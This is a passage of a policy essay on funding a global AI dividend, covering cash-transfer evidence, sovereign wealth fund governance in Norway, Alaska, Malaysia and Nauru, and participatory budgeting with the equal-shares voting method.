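Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, returned to the same area and recorded more than 100,000 births. In families that received cash around a pregnancy, 48% fewer babies died before their first birthday, about 19 fewer per thousand births. Women worked about half as much in the months around the birth, and hospital deliveries rose by 45%. The benefit faded quickly if the cash came more than three months from the birth. A regular dividend would reach every pregnancy, not just those that happen to coincide with a single grant. At $120 a person, a family of four would get $480 every year, about half the Kenyan grant.

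The gains from cash are not limited to Kenya. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combined 115 studies of 72 programmes and found clear gains on ten of thirteen outcomes, including income, food security and the amount people work. Extras attached to the cash have a weaker record. In Ethiopia, cash helped but the effect of therapy was less clear (Tanis, 2026, *What is the best way to tackle poverty in Ethiopia?*). In Liberia, planning their spending together helped couples get more out of the money but had a bad result for some families (Tanis, 2026, *Needy couples got cash and a spending plan*).

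GiveDirectly is running a larger test in Malawi, where it is paying up to 230,000 adults in two districts about $700 each, roughly what the country produces per person in a year (Knight 2026, *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*). If everyone gets the full amount, the payments will total about $161 million of the $198 million budget. The remaining fifth presumably covers delivery, research and other costs.

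The main gap in the evidence is that none of these programmes covers a whole country. The cash in Egger and colleagues' experiment was less than 0.1% of Kenya's output, too little to move the exchange rate. An equal dividend of $120 each would bring Malawi money from abroad worth about 17% of its national output every year. Paying the poorest $1,233 each would bring in nearly 90% if half of Malawians qualified. Recipients would need to change the dollars into kwacha, the local currency, which could raise its value and make Malawi's tobacco and tea too expensive for foreign buyers. If the central bank printed kwacha to buy the dollars, prices at home could rise instead.

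### What cash cannot do

Giving people cash is a poor way to fund things that benefit everyone. Suppose a worldwide early-warning system for epidemics costs $10 billion a year, or $1.20 a person. Almost everyone might gladly pay $1.20 to have it, but no one person's contribution would determine whether it exists, so everyone has a reason to keep the money. The fund could set aside the $10 billion before paying dividends, which would cut a $120 dividend by 1%. But people would still have to decide together how much to set aside and what to buy with it.

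Cash gave people in the Kenyan villages only limited protection during COVID-19. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that payments slightly reduced hunger and depression, but recipients lost the extra income their new businesses had brought. The farming lean season came at the same time and may explain part of the loss.

Some proposals would therefore spend the money on shared goods. The Global Justice Project's *Chapter 2. How to Get There* describes a world fund for health, education and climate infrastructure. The Environmental Change Institute's *AI wealth should contribute environmental and development goals argues ECI researcher* reports a suggestion that AI firms contribute voluntarily, in line with existing global funds for development and climate. These plans can pay for things a dividend leaves out, but somebody has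 to choose the projects.

Reaching everyone would also be difficult. Kenya was an unusually easy place to try this, because an estimated 96% of households had a mobile money account in 2014. According to Crónica Viva, the World Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of the extremely poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by conflict and weak government, or in both. In some of those places, no phone company or bank can deliver a payment. The fund would also need proof that each recipient is a real person who has not already enrolled.

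A hostile government could tax the payments, order phone companies to block them, or refuse to let some groups register. It could also cut its own spending on the poor by the same amount, which would be hardest to stop because it breaks none of the fund's rules. The fund could hold people's money until it was safe to pay, but then they would get nothing when they needed it most.

Even a cash programme with simple rules needs somebody in charge. A study reported in Mwale's *Malawi cash transfers safety net struggle* (2026) concluded that the Malawian government's own cash programme for poor households now runs on donors' terms and timelines. The main donor to GiveDirectly's programme in Malawi is Melanie Perkins, who runs the software company Canva. Perkins wanted a country that was peaceful but extremely poor, according to ETTV America's *鼓勵創業！非洲這國每人普發2.2萬 23萬人受惠* (2026). Choosing peaceful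 countries is a sensible way to make a programme work, but as a rule for a global fund it would put people in war zones last.

Choosing recipients by poverty alone raises different problems. Our World in Data puts 43% of people in sub-Saharan Africa below $3 a day, against fewer than 2% in South Asia. More than 80% of South Asians live on $3 to $10 a day. A strict $3 cutoff would therefore leave out nearly all of South Asia, including hundreds of millions of people who are only slightly better off than those who qualify.

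### Handing out shares instead of cash

Since much AI wealth may take the form of company shares, the fund could give each person shares and then close down. Nobody would need to manage investments or set a yearly payout. Russia and Czechoslovakia did something similar by giving citizens vouchers to exchange for stakes in state companies.

In Russia, people could sell their vouchers to anyone. Many knew little about markets and badly needed cash, so they sold cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova blames these sales for the concentration of wealth that followed and the rise of the oligarchs, but there were other causes. Managers and workers could buy controlling stakes in many firms on easy terms, and some of the largest fortunes came from a later scheme in which a few bankers got stakes in oil and metal companies in return for loans to the government.

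Yelizarova thinks Czechoslovakia did better because its government explained the scheme to the public and its economy was more stable. Its vouchers were also harder to sell. But most people handed their voucher points to investment funds, so a small group of managers gained control even though ownership was formally widespread. Some of these managers later stripped companies of their assets, which Czechs called "tunnelling".

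The same could easily happen with AI shares. An equal split of Sanders's $7 trillion stake would give each person about $840, more than Malawi produces per person in a year. A broker who offered $300 on the spot would find many sellers. A right to income that nobody can sell would protect against this, but the Kenyan results suggest that a lump sum is often most useful to a poor family, so the fund itself could offer advances on future dividends at a fair price. For children, Yelizarova points to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American nation that shares casino revenue among its members and keeps children's shares in trust until they grow up.

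Cash seems safer than shares for most people, but paying cash means a fund has to keep the shares and someone has to run the fund.

### The decisions that remain

An equal worldwide dividend would settle how to divide the money between countries and let recipients decide what to buy with it. People would still have to decide together how to invest the fund, how to vote its shares and how much to spend on joint projects. The yearly payout may also become harder to control, since everyone would gain from a larger cheque. Alaska's legislators, who can change the state's oil dividend, already face that pressure.

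Someone must also decide which places receive a dividend first, whether to pay it monthly or in one sum, and what to do with the money meant for people the fund cannot reach. The fund would make most of these choices rarely and in public, so there would be far fewer openings for lobbying than in a yearly round of grants. But each choice would move a great deal of money. Africa has about 19% of the world's people and roughly 14% of its adults, so paying only adults, as GiveDirectly does in the Kenyan trial, would shift about $50 billion of every $1 trillion from Africa to other continents.

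## Can a sovereign wealth fund be run for the whole world?

Paying a dividend from AI shares requires an owner that will hold them for decades without stealing them or letting politicians spend them early. Sovereign wealth funds have the longest record of doing this, and Sanders named Norway's and Alaska's funds as models for an American one. Schena (2026) reports in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June wanted AI companies to hand half their stock to such a fund.

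### How Norway runs its fund

Norway's Oil Fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, holds about $2.1 trillion, or roughly $375,000 for each Norwegian. The state pays in its income from oil and gas. The fund invests only abroad, so no Norwegian company can lobby it to buy shares. Control runs down a chain:

1. Parliament passed the law behind the fund and approves the main choices about risk. It also decides, in each year's state budget, how much money to take out.
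2. The finance ministry sets the strategy. It puts 70% of the money in shares and 30% in bonds, and it chooses an index of thousands of companies for the fund to follow.
3. The central bank, Norges Bank, does the investing. The government appoints the bank's board, and the board hires the head of the investment arm. Ministers have no say in which companies it buys.
4. The Council on Ethics, a small group of outside experts, investigates companies that the fund owns. Until November 2025 it could recommend that the bank sell a company's shares or put the company under observation, and the bank made the final decision.
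5. The bank publishes all its holdings and its votes at shareholder meetings. The ministry reports to parliament every year on returns and costs.

Clever investing explains very little of the fund's success. The Norwegian government reported in its 2026 white paper that about 97% of the fund's value came from the money paid in and the return on the ministry's index. The bank beat that index by an average of 0.12 percentage points a year over two decades, and its costs in 2025 were 0.038% of assets. A global fund could easily copy this investment approach, because any competent manager can follow an index, but restraint in spending is harder to copy.

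Norway ties its spending from the fund to the return it expects after inflation, so that the fund keeps its buying power on average. Politicians set the limit at 4% of the fund a year in 2001 and lowered it to 3% in 2017 because they expected smaller returns. Today 3% is about $63 billion, or $11,000 per Norwegian. Governments are supposed to spend well below the limit in normal years so that they can spend more in bad ones, as they did in the 2020 pandemic.

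The limit is only a guideline, and a simple majority in parliament could take out twice as much in the next budget. It has lasted 25 years because every government has accepted it. The fund's growth made it easy to accept, since spending could rise every few years without breaking the limit. The fund now pays for about 27% of the state budget. If it lost 30% of its value, which has not happened under the guideline, and withdrawals fell by the same share, the government would have to find about 8% of its budget somewhere else.

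### The dispute over big technology companies

In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machines, on the Council's advice. The Council had concluded that Israeli authorities were using Caterpillar's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", and Senator Lindsey Graham, a Trump ally, suggested tariffs and the loss of visas, according to The New Arab's *US 'very troubled' by Norway wealth fund's divestment from Caterpillar*. Bloomberg's *Norway's Leader Defends Wealth Fund in Message to US Senator* (2025) reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Graham that the sale was not a political decision.

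The Council next planned to examine technology companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's owner. A UN special rapporteur had accused all three of giving Israel's government broad access to their cloud and AI services. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, feared that the fund would have to sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies. It would then no longer be a broad index fund, which he thought would threaten the welfare state. The seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15% of its shareholdings, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025). Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) valued the technology holdings the fund might have had to sell at up to $230 billion, about 11% of its value.

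On 4 November parliament voted 85 to 17 for a pause (Bloomberg, *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments*, 2025). The Labour government's usual allies on the left opposed it, so Labour relied on the centre-right opposition. Labour presented the motion on the day of the vote, with no committee stage or hearing, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norway, which campaigns against nuclear weapons.

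Three days later the Norwegian Ministry of Finance issued temporary rules, set out in *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). The Council may still investigate companies, but it can only pass its findings to the bank and no longer publishes them. The bank may not exclude a company on ethical grounds, but it can talk to the company, vote its shares or sell them under its ordinary investment mandate.

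Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the Council in protest, said the technology holdings had never been at risk (*Bloomberg's Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says (2025)*). The record gives her some support. The Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* counts 88 companies that the bank excluded on the Council's advice in eleven years, out of more than 1,000 cases. In at least seven cases the bank chose a milder step than the Council had recommended, so it was free to refuse. But refusing would have been awkward because the Council published its advice. The bank would have had to reject a public finding against Microsoft or accept it and face Washington's reaction.

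A committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former head of the central bank, proposed permanent rules in October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) lists the main changes. The bank would normally try to influence a company before selling its shares. The Council would assess the risk of serious ethical breaches but would no longer recommend what to do. The bank would keep publishing exclusions and the reasons for them. The fund would also be allowed to buy shares in nuclear-weapons makers in allied countries, the proposal that drew most of the anger in Norway.

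The committee also wants the bank to weigh whether a sale would make the fund less diversified and whether it might provoke another country to retaliate. Schjerva (2026) points out in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* that this would give the most protection to the largest companies and to companies from powerful countries. This seems right, and the proposal sets no size above which the concern applies. A public consultation comes next, then a government proposal and a decision in parliament (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026).

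Norway is a rich ally of the United States with an elected parliament and clear rules, but American threats over one sale of shares in a bulldozer maker helped to change those rules in ten weeks.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has saved oil money in a fund since 1976. The fund holds $91 billion and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution bars politicians from spending the principal, but a simple majority of legislators can spend the investment earnings, which sit in a separate account.

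A 1980s law set the dividend by formula:

total for dividends = ½ × 21% × (the fund's realised income over the last five years)

If the fund earned an average of $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion. The formula takes 21% of that, or $4.2 billion, and gives half to residents. Split among about 630,000 people, the $2.1 billion comes to about $3,300 each. Using five years of income stops one bad year from wiping out the cheque.

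For more than three decades the state followed the formula. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to run the government. Then oil prices collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends. Each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but in 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve dividends every year, whatever the formula gives, and that the governor can veto that money like any other spending.

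In 2018 Alaska's legislature capped yearly withdrawals from the state's Permanent Fund at 5.25% of its average value over five years, falling to 5% from 2021. The money could now pay for schools, roads and police as well as dividends. But legislators left the old dividend formula in law and did not decide how to split the money between dividends and public services.

They have fought over the split every year since. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise of full dividends, then vetoed more than $400 million of other spending in 2019 and faced a recall campaign. In 2022, when oil was expensive, residents got a record dividend of more than $3,200 each. Schena reports that the 2026 dividend is $1,200. That costs about $760 million, a fifth of what the cap lets the state withdraw.

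Alaska's legislators have kept to the withdrawal cap and have not spent the principal. But they negotiate the dividend every year, because the 2018 law did not set its size. A global fund would also have to divide its money between dividends and joint projects such as epidemic warning. Its founders would do better to fix the split at the start than to leave it to a yearly vote.

### A payment that is harder to cut

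The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, pays each member $3,000 to $6,000 from its casino income twice a year, according to Yelizarova. Tribal law makes the payment an entitlement, whereas Alaska can shrink its dividend in any budget.

Under federal law, a tribe also needs the US Department of the Interior to approve its plan before it can pay casino profits to its members. The Cherokee plan gives half the profits to members and half to the tribal government, so payments and government spending do not compete for the money every year. Changing the split would require a new plan and a new approval.

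The size of each payment still depends on the casino's profits. A guaranteed share protects people from politicians but not from bad years, which a fund could smooth out. The tribe also has only about 16,000 members, who elect the council that runs it. A global fund would need an outsider to do the department's job, and every possible outsider is a government whose own citizens want the money.

### Two funds that lost the money

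As Malaysia's prime minister, Najib Razak set up a state investment company called 1MDB in 2009. It ran mostly on borrowed money and had no oil savings to invest. Najib also chaired the company's board of advisers and, as finance minister, ran the ministry that owned it. The company's articles of association required the prime minister's written approval for major investments and for appointing or removing directors.

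The theft began within months. 1MDB agreed to put $1 billion into a venture with a private oil company, PetroSaudi, and $700 million of it went to a firm owned by Low Taek Jho, a financier with no official post. In 2012 and 2013 the bank Goldman Sachs raised $6.5 billion for 1MDB by selling bonds and earned about $600 million in fees, far above the usual rate. American prosecutors estimated that more than $4.5 billion disappeared in all. About $681 million went into Najib's bank accounts, and some of the rest paid for the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*.

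1MDB had a board and outside auditors and answered to parliament, but none of them could stop Prime Minister Najib Razak, who controlled the people above them. In July 2015, as the investigation neared him, Najib replaced the attorney general and sacked his deputy prime minister, who had asked questions about the fund. The new attorney general cleared Najib, and the government made the state auditor's report an official secret.

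Najib approved the fund's investments, chose its directors and could replace the prosecutor, powers that should have been held by different people. The case survived because reporters and foreign prosecutors kept pursuing it, mainly in the United States, Switzerland and Singapore, where Najib had no power. Malaysian voters removed him in 2018, and a Malaysian court convicted him in 2020.

Nauru lost its money more openly. The Pacific island grew rich on phosphate and saved part of the income in a trust. Around 1990 the trust was worth more than A$1 billion, or about A$100,000 per resident. Ministers drew on it to cover budget deficits and borrowed against its property. The government also invested in hotels, an airline and a London musical that closed within weeks. In 2004 creditors took over the trust's best-known asset, a 52-storey tower in Melbourne, and sold it.

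Nauru had no working limit on withdrawals, and it published so little that few citizens could see how fast the money was going. In 2015 the island set up a new trust with contributions from Australia and Taiwan. The contributors sit on the committee that runs it, and the government may not withdraw anything until 2033. The new rules look much safer, but Nauru's government had to share control with foreign donors to get them.

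### Do governance standards help?

In 2008 a group of countries with sovereign wealth funds, working with the International Monetary Fund, agreed on 24 voluntary rules, the Santiago Principles. They cover a fund's legal basis, the separation of its owner from its managers, and its handling of risk. Under the principles, a fund should have a clear public policy on withdrawals and disclose any investment it makes for reasons other than profit. The principles were partly a response to Western governments' worry that foreign state funds would buy companies for political ends. Members report on their own compliance, and nobody can punish a fund that falls short.

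Outsiders also score funds. Edwin Truman, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, built a scoreboard whose 2019 edition has 33 items on structure, governance, transparency and behaviour. The consultancy Global SWF asks 25 questions, ten on governance, ten on sustainability and five on resilience. Both rely on what a fund publishes, so they measure its written rules better than how the people behind those rules act. Norway's fund would probably have lost few points on either when parliament suspended its exclusion rules in a single day in November 2025.

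There seems to be no good evidence that a higher governance score leads to better results. Well-run countries tend to have well-run funds, so comparing scores cannot easily separate the effect of the fund's governance from that of the country's. Research on political control is more useful. Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013), found that funds with politicians in their governance invested more at home and bought into industries at high prices, which tended to fall later. Funds that used outside managers did better. The politicians may not have caused the bad timing, since governments that interfere in their funds may differ in other ways.

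*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) found that companies' shares rose less when a state fund bought in than when a comparable private investor did, and that the gap was wider when the fund took board seats. This is evidence that the plan to give the public seats on AI companies' boards could lower the companies' share prices, although Sanders would accept that in return for control over a dangerous technology.

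### A fund with no state above it

Norwegian voters elect the parliament, the government answers to parliament, and the government appoints the board of the bank that runs the fund. Anyone who mismanages the fund answers to somebody who can dismiss them. A global fund would have no elected parliament at the top, no tax authority to refill it and no court with clear power over it.

The United Nations pension fund, which invests about $100 billion for staff and retirees of many nationalities, works without a parliament. The UN secretary-general is responsible for its investments, and its board gives equal weight to member states, employers and staff. But it owes fixed pensions to people with employment contracts, so states have little reason to fight over who receives the money, whereas they would fight hard over a fund that paid everyone.

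If states appointed the managers of a global fund, the most promising existing model would be a board split between contributors and recipients, like the health fund's. It would still need a rule for deadlock, because a body that appoints by consensus can stop working. The United States blocked new judges on the World Trade Organization's appeals panel for years, and since December 2019 the panel has had too few members to hear a case. A global fund could avoid this by letting managers stay in office until a successor is approved, or by having a panel of central bank governors choose if the board cannot agree.

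If a simple majority of governments could dismiss the fund's managers at any time, the managers would follow whichever governments held the majority. Giving managers a single long term, and allowing their removal only for misconduct confirmed by independent judges, would make them harder to bully, but it would also make bad managers harder to remove.

The fund's legal status matters as much as its board. UN bodies are immune from national courts, and American judges cited that immunity when they dismissed a claim by Haitians over a cholera outbreak that UN peacekeepers had started. The same protection would have helped the people who stole from Malaysia's 1MDB fund, whom foreign prosecutors exposed. A global fund's assets could be immune from seizure while its staff remained open to prosecution for theft.

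Even that immunity would depend on the US government, because most leading AI companies are American and American law governs their shares. In 2021 the United States froze about $7 billion that belonged to Afghanistan's central bank, and in 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. A fund can spread its bonds and bank accounts over many countries, but its stakes in American companies would remain subject to American law.

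Norwegians also defend their fund because it pays for more than a quarter of their state budget. Divided among everyone on Earth, the same $2.1 trillion would come to about $250 each, and withdrawing 3% a year would give each person less than $8. Few people would protest to protect so small a sum, so a global fund would need stronger written rules than Norway's. Its founding charter should set the withdrawal limit, and changing it should require a large majority of contributors and recipients together. The limit should not be permanent, since Norway had good reason to lower its own from 4% to 3%.

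### Owning the companies that need rules

A global fund with AI shares would lose money from strict regulation, just as a government that owns part of an AI company would, so its managers and the governments that depend on its payouts would have a reason to prefer light rules. For example, Stoltenberg's main argument for suspending the ethics rules of Norway's fund was the value of its shares in American technology companies, even though Norway did not regulate those companies and owned only a small part of each.

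Japan's tobacco policy shows what can happen when a government owns part of an industry it regulates. The finance ministry owns about a third of Japan Tobacco and oversees the tobacco business. Parliament passed the first national indoor smoking limits with penalties only in 2018, and it exempted many small restaurants. Tobacco farmers and restaurant owners also lobbied against strict rules, so state ownership was probably only one cause of the delay and the exemption.

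The strength of the temptation depends on how widely a fund spreads its money and its payouts. The table assumes that a new safety law cuts the value of AI companies by 10%, and that the fund holds $7 trillion and pays out 3% a year.

| Fund | Yearly payout per person | Yearly loss per person from the law |
|---|---|---|
| All in AI shares, for Americans only | $618 | $62 |
| All in AI shares, for everyone on Earth | $25 | $2.50 |
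| World index with 15% in AI companies, for everyone on Earth | $25 | $0.38 |

An individual American might complain about $62, and almost nobody elsewhere would notice 38 cents, but governments would notice more. Even a modest dividend would be large relative to the output of a country as poor as Malawi, so its government might well oppose strict AI rules in international talks.

One response to this conflict is passive ownership, in which managers follow an index and never choose companies. This stops them doing favours for a particular firm, but the fund still has an interest in share prices. Norway's fund is already close to passive, and that made the problem worse. Stoltenberg argued that an index fund could not reasonably drop the largest companies in the index.

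A diversified portfolio is a better answer. The fund would gradually sell most of its AI shares and buy shares across the whole economy. It would then lose money when an AI company harms other businesses, for example if its system helps criminals shut down banks and hospitals. That brings the fund's interest closer to the public's. But the portfolio's value doesn't reflect harm to people without shares. If AI replaces workers, wages fall and profits may rise, and the fund would gain. Selling the AI shares would also give up the control that Sanders wants, and if AI companies keep growing, they will come to make up much of the portfolio anyway.

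The fund could instead keep the shares and give the votes to a separate body whose members gain nothing from the share price. Anthropic has a version of this, a trust whose members own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change that arrangement without the trustees' consent. A public fund's charter could require the voting body's consent to any such change.

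Such a body's power would depend on the size of its stake. Norway's fund owned about 1% of Tesla when it voted against Elon Musk's trillion-dollar pay package in November 2025, and the package passed easily. With the 50% stake that Sanders proposes, the separate body would be one of the most powerful committees in the world, and the governments that depend on the dividend would be the wrong ones to choose its members.

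## Can people in many countries vote on a shared budget?

Even a well-run fund needs someone to choose its joint projects, and investment managers have no special claim to that role. Participatory budgeting lets residents propose projects and vote on them. The method began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, a city of about 1.2 million people in southern Brazil, and has since spread to more than 70 countries. Nearly all the schemes are local, though Portugal and South Korea have run national ones. There seems to be no worldwide scheme.

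### The yearly cycle

Brazil's left-wing Workers' Party introduced participatory budgeting soon after it won its first city halls, partly to stop politicians from trading public works for votes. Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, describes the cycle in Porto Alegre and other large cities:

1. Residents meet in open neighbourhood assemblies. City staff report on the works approved the year before, and residents list what they need and elect representatives.
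2. The representatives meet across the city and rank the requests from each area.
3. A council of residents and officials turns the rankings into an investment plan. It checks whether projects are workable and gives extra weight to places with more people, more poverty or worse services.
4. The city's legislature votes on the budget. The city then builds the projects, and the representatives report faults and delays to the mayor.

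The mayor does not have to build everything in the plan, because Brazilian budgets only set out what a city may spend. But residents get a public list of promises, which makes it easier to see when one is broken.

Many newer schemes rely more on a ballot than on meetings. Paris has run one since 2014. For the 2027 round, residents can submit ideas until the end of January, city staff will study them from February to June, and the vote is in September, according to Ville de Paris' *Appel à projets destiné aux associations*. An idea must come from a resident, serve the general interest, fall within the city's powers and add nothing to the city's running costs. Because of the last condition, Parisians can vote to build a library but not to hire a librarian, and a global fund with the same rule could build clinics but not staff them.

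### Who takes part

Fewer than 1,000 people took part in Porto Alegre's budget assemblies in the first two years. The city then built what the early assemblies had asked for, and attendance rose to 8,000 in 1992 and to more than 20,000 a year around 2000, or about 1.5% of residents. In smaller Brazilian towns, attendance often reached 20% of residents. People seem to have joined once they saw results, so a global fund would do well to start with a few projects it can finish quickly.

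When participation is voluntary, educated and well-off people are usually overrepresented. But a 2002 survey in Porto Alegre found that people at the assemblies were poorer than the average resident and more likely to be women, retired or unskilled workers. They were also more likely to support the Workers' Party. Poorer people may have been more likely to attend because the assemblies mostly discussed housing, paving and sewers, which richer districts already had. However, the representatives they elected to the top council had more education or income than the average resident.

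Turnout in city budget votes varies widely. Ville de Paris' *Les lauréats 2025* (2025) counts 162,395 votes, about 8% of the population if each came from a different person. *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (2025) reports that votes in São Paulo fell from 43,000 in 2021 to 6,070 in 2025, or 0.05% of residents. The study suggests that people doubted the process would change anything, that poorer groups lacked digital tools and that the city publicised it badly.

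### Health spending and infant deaths in Brazil

Gonçalves provides some of the best evidence that participatory budgeting changes what governments do. The study covers 3,650 Brazilian municipalities from 1990 to 2004 and compares how spending changed in the 228 that adopted the method with how it changed in the rest, allowing for the mayor's party, the size of the budget and trends in each state. Adopters moved an extra 2 to 3 percentage points of their budgets into health and sanitation, from an average of about 11% in 1990. They did not spend more in total, so the money came out of other services such as housing and education. Infant deaths fell by 1 to 2 per 1,000 infants, or 5% to 10% of the 1990 rate.

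The main doubt is that mayors chose whether to adopt the method, and the places that did were already richer, more urban and better educated. Gonçalves also matched each one with the non-adopting area closest to it in income or schooling, and the overall pattern held. But matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. For example, a mayor who cared about poor districts might have started the assemblies but would have built the sewers without them.

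A study by Touchton and Wampler, summarised by Good Authority, found a larger effect, with infant mortality almost 20% lower in cities that had used the method for more than eight years. The two studies disagree on education spending, which rose in adopting cities according to Touchton and Wampler but fell according to Gonçalves. Touchton and Wampler also found a stronger effect under Workers' Party mayors, while Gonçalves found that the mayor's party made no difference. Both found fewer infant deaths, though, plausibly because assemblies could easily find urgent needs that officials had neglected, such as sewers. In 1991 fewer than one in five Brazilian households had a connection to a public sewer.

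The assemblies also had a lot of money to spend. Brazilian cities typically gave 5% to 15% of their budgets to projects that residents chose, and some gave all their investment money, according to *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (2025). The results may not carry over to schemes that offer much less money.

### Decline in Porto Alegre and elsewhere

The Workers' Party lost the mayoralty of Porto Alegre in 2004. The next mayor, José Fogaça, kept the assemblies but added partnerships with charities and businesses, which reduced what residents could decide directly, according to SDG16+. *The Perilous Paths of Deeper Democracy* (Melgar, 2015) traces how the scheme weakened under a series of conservative governments. The city suspended it in 2017. *Instability and decline of participatory budgeting in brazilian and portuguese municipalities (2016-2019)* (2023) found that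 the number of local schemes fell by more than 80% in Brazil and almost 22% in Portugal between 2016 and 2019.

Party politics only partly explains the decline. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* found, in data from 1996 to 2016, that cities with larger budgets and more investment were more likely to adopt participatory budgeting and keep it. As new fiscal laws left cities with less money to invest, even the Workers' Party stopped promoting it. A global fund with its own income would be safer from that problem than a city, but the public's share would be as easy to cut as Alaska's dividend unless the charter set its size.

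### Two national schemes

In 2017, Portugal ran the first nationwide participatory budget, according to the OECD's *Portugal Participatory Budget*. The government offered €3 million, about 29 cents per resident. People sent in 1,015 ideas, which ministries turned into 599 projects. No project could cost more than €300,000 or involve building infrastructure. The public cast 78,815 votes, fewer than one for every 100 residents, and 38 projects won. The government raised the budget to €5 million in 2018, when a village sweets fair came first (Público, 2018).

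In Portugal's 2017 national participatory budget, 58% of votes went to regional projects and the rest to national ones. The OECD page concludes that a national scheme should give each region its own pot, so that regions do not compete for money. This advice probably applies even more to countries sharing a budget.

South Korea has required its local governments to use participatory budgeting since 2011 and added a national scheme for the 2018 budget. Citizens propose projects, ministries screen them for eligibility, and a citizen panel ranks those that pass before the government writes its budget. BizHankook's *The 'Moon Jae-in Brand' Participatory Budgeting System Continues to Shrink* reports that the national scheme grew from 42 billion won (about $30 million) in its first year to 143 billion won in 2022, then fell to 17 billion won in 2024. Moon, who introduced the scheme as president,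 left office in 2022, and the cuts came under his conservative successor.

President Lee Jae Myung's government is now expanding it again. In January 2026 it doubled the panel to about 600 people and opened recruitment to everyone, according to Asia Economy's *Is This Budget Really Necessary?* Citizens can also propose cuts to existing programmes, and the best ideas earn rewards of up to 6 million won (about $4,000). *Government Receives 381.3 Billion Won Request for 2027 Participatory Budgeting* (Baegun, 2026) reports that in June ministries requested 381 billion won for 43 citizen projects in 2027, almost 13 times the 2026 sum. Even if every request succeeded, citizens would have chosen less than 0.05% of the 825 trillion won national budget.

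Neither scheme tells us much about a vote over large sums, because so little was at stake for each person.

### Why the counting rule matters

Most cities that let residents vote on a budget fund the project with the most votes, then the next, and skip any project that costs more than the money left. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) calls this the greedy rule. This rule can leave a large minority with none of the projects it voted for.

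Suppose 90 voters share $90,000, and every project costs $30,000. Sixty voters live in the north and all back the same three northern projects. Thirty live in the south and all back one southern project. Each northern project gets 60 votes and the southern one gets 30. If the projects with the most votes are funded, all the money goes to the north, and the south gets nothing even though it has a third of the voters.

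The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here $1,000, which can go only to projects that the voter supports. A project wins when its supporters can pay for it together.

| Step | Project funded | Each supporter pays | Each northerner has left | Each southerner has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | – | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | First northern project | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
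| 2 | Second northern project | $500 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 3 | Southern project | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

The north gets two-thirds of the money and the south gets one-third, in line with their numbers. The order of the steps follows a rule. For each remaining project, the method finds the lowest price *p* that solves

sum over the project's supporters of min(money left, *p*) = cost of the project

Each supporter pays *p*, or everything they have left if that is less. The project with the lowest *p* is funded next. At the start, *p* is $500 for each northern project and $1,000 for the southern one, so a northern project is funded first. This simplest version of the method counts all the projects a voter supports as equally valuable to that voter.

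The method often leaves money unspent. If the northern projects cost $28,000 each and the southern one cost $33,000, the southerners would be $3,000 short, and the first count would spend only $56,000. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) explains how the Polish town of Wieliczka dealt with this in its 2023 "Green Million" vote. The town reran the count with slightly larger shares for everyone, and kept raising them until no other project could fit in the budget. If a round overspent, it used the previous round's result. In the example, the southern project would win once each share reached $1,100, and the total of $89,000 would still be within the budget.

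Aarau in Switzerland also used equal shares in 2023, to divide 50,000 francs among 33 proposed projects. About 1,800 of its 22,000 residents voted, each with ten points to spread over the projects. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports that the method funded 17 projects, whereas simple counting would have funded only seven, which were more expensive. Every district got some money, which would not have happened under simple counting. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) recounted the ballots from 35 votes and found that equal shares was fairer on every measure tested, with a small loss in total voter satisfaction.

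Equal shares can reject popular projects. In the example, the third northern project gets twice as many votes as the southern project and still loses. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) found that in real elections, too, equal shares often drops some of the four most popular projects. A city would have to explain this to its residents, as Aarau did on its website before the vote.

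Equal shares has a more serious flaw when used across countries, because it allocates money by the number of voters rather than residents. If two cities of the same size shared a budget, and one had Paris's turnout and the other São Paulo's, the first would control more than 99% of the money. A global fund could avoid this by first dividing the money between countries by population, then using equal shares within each one.

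### Who can capture the vote?

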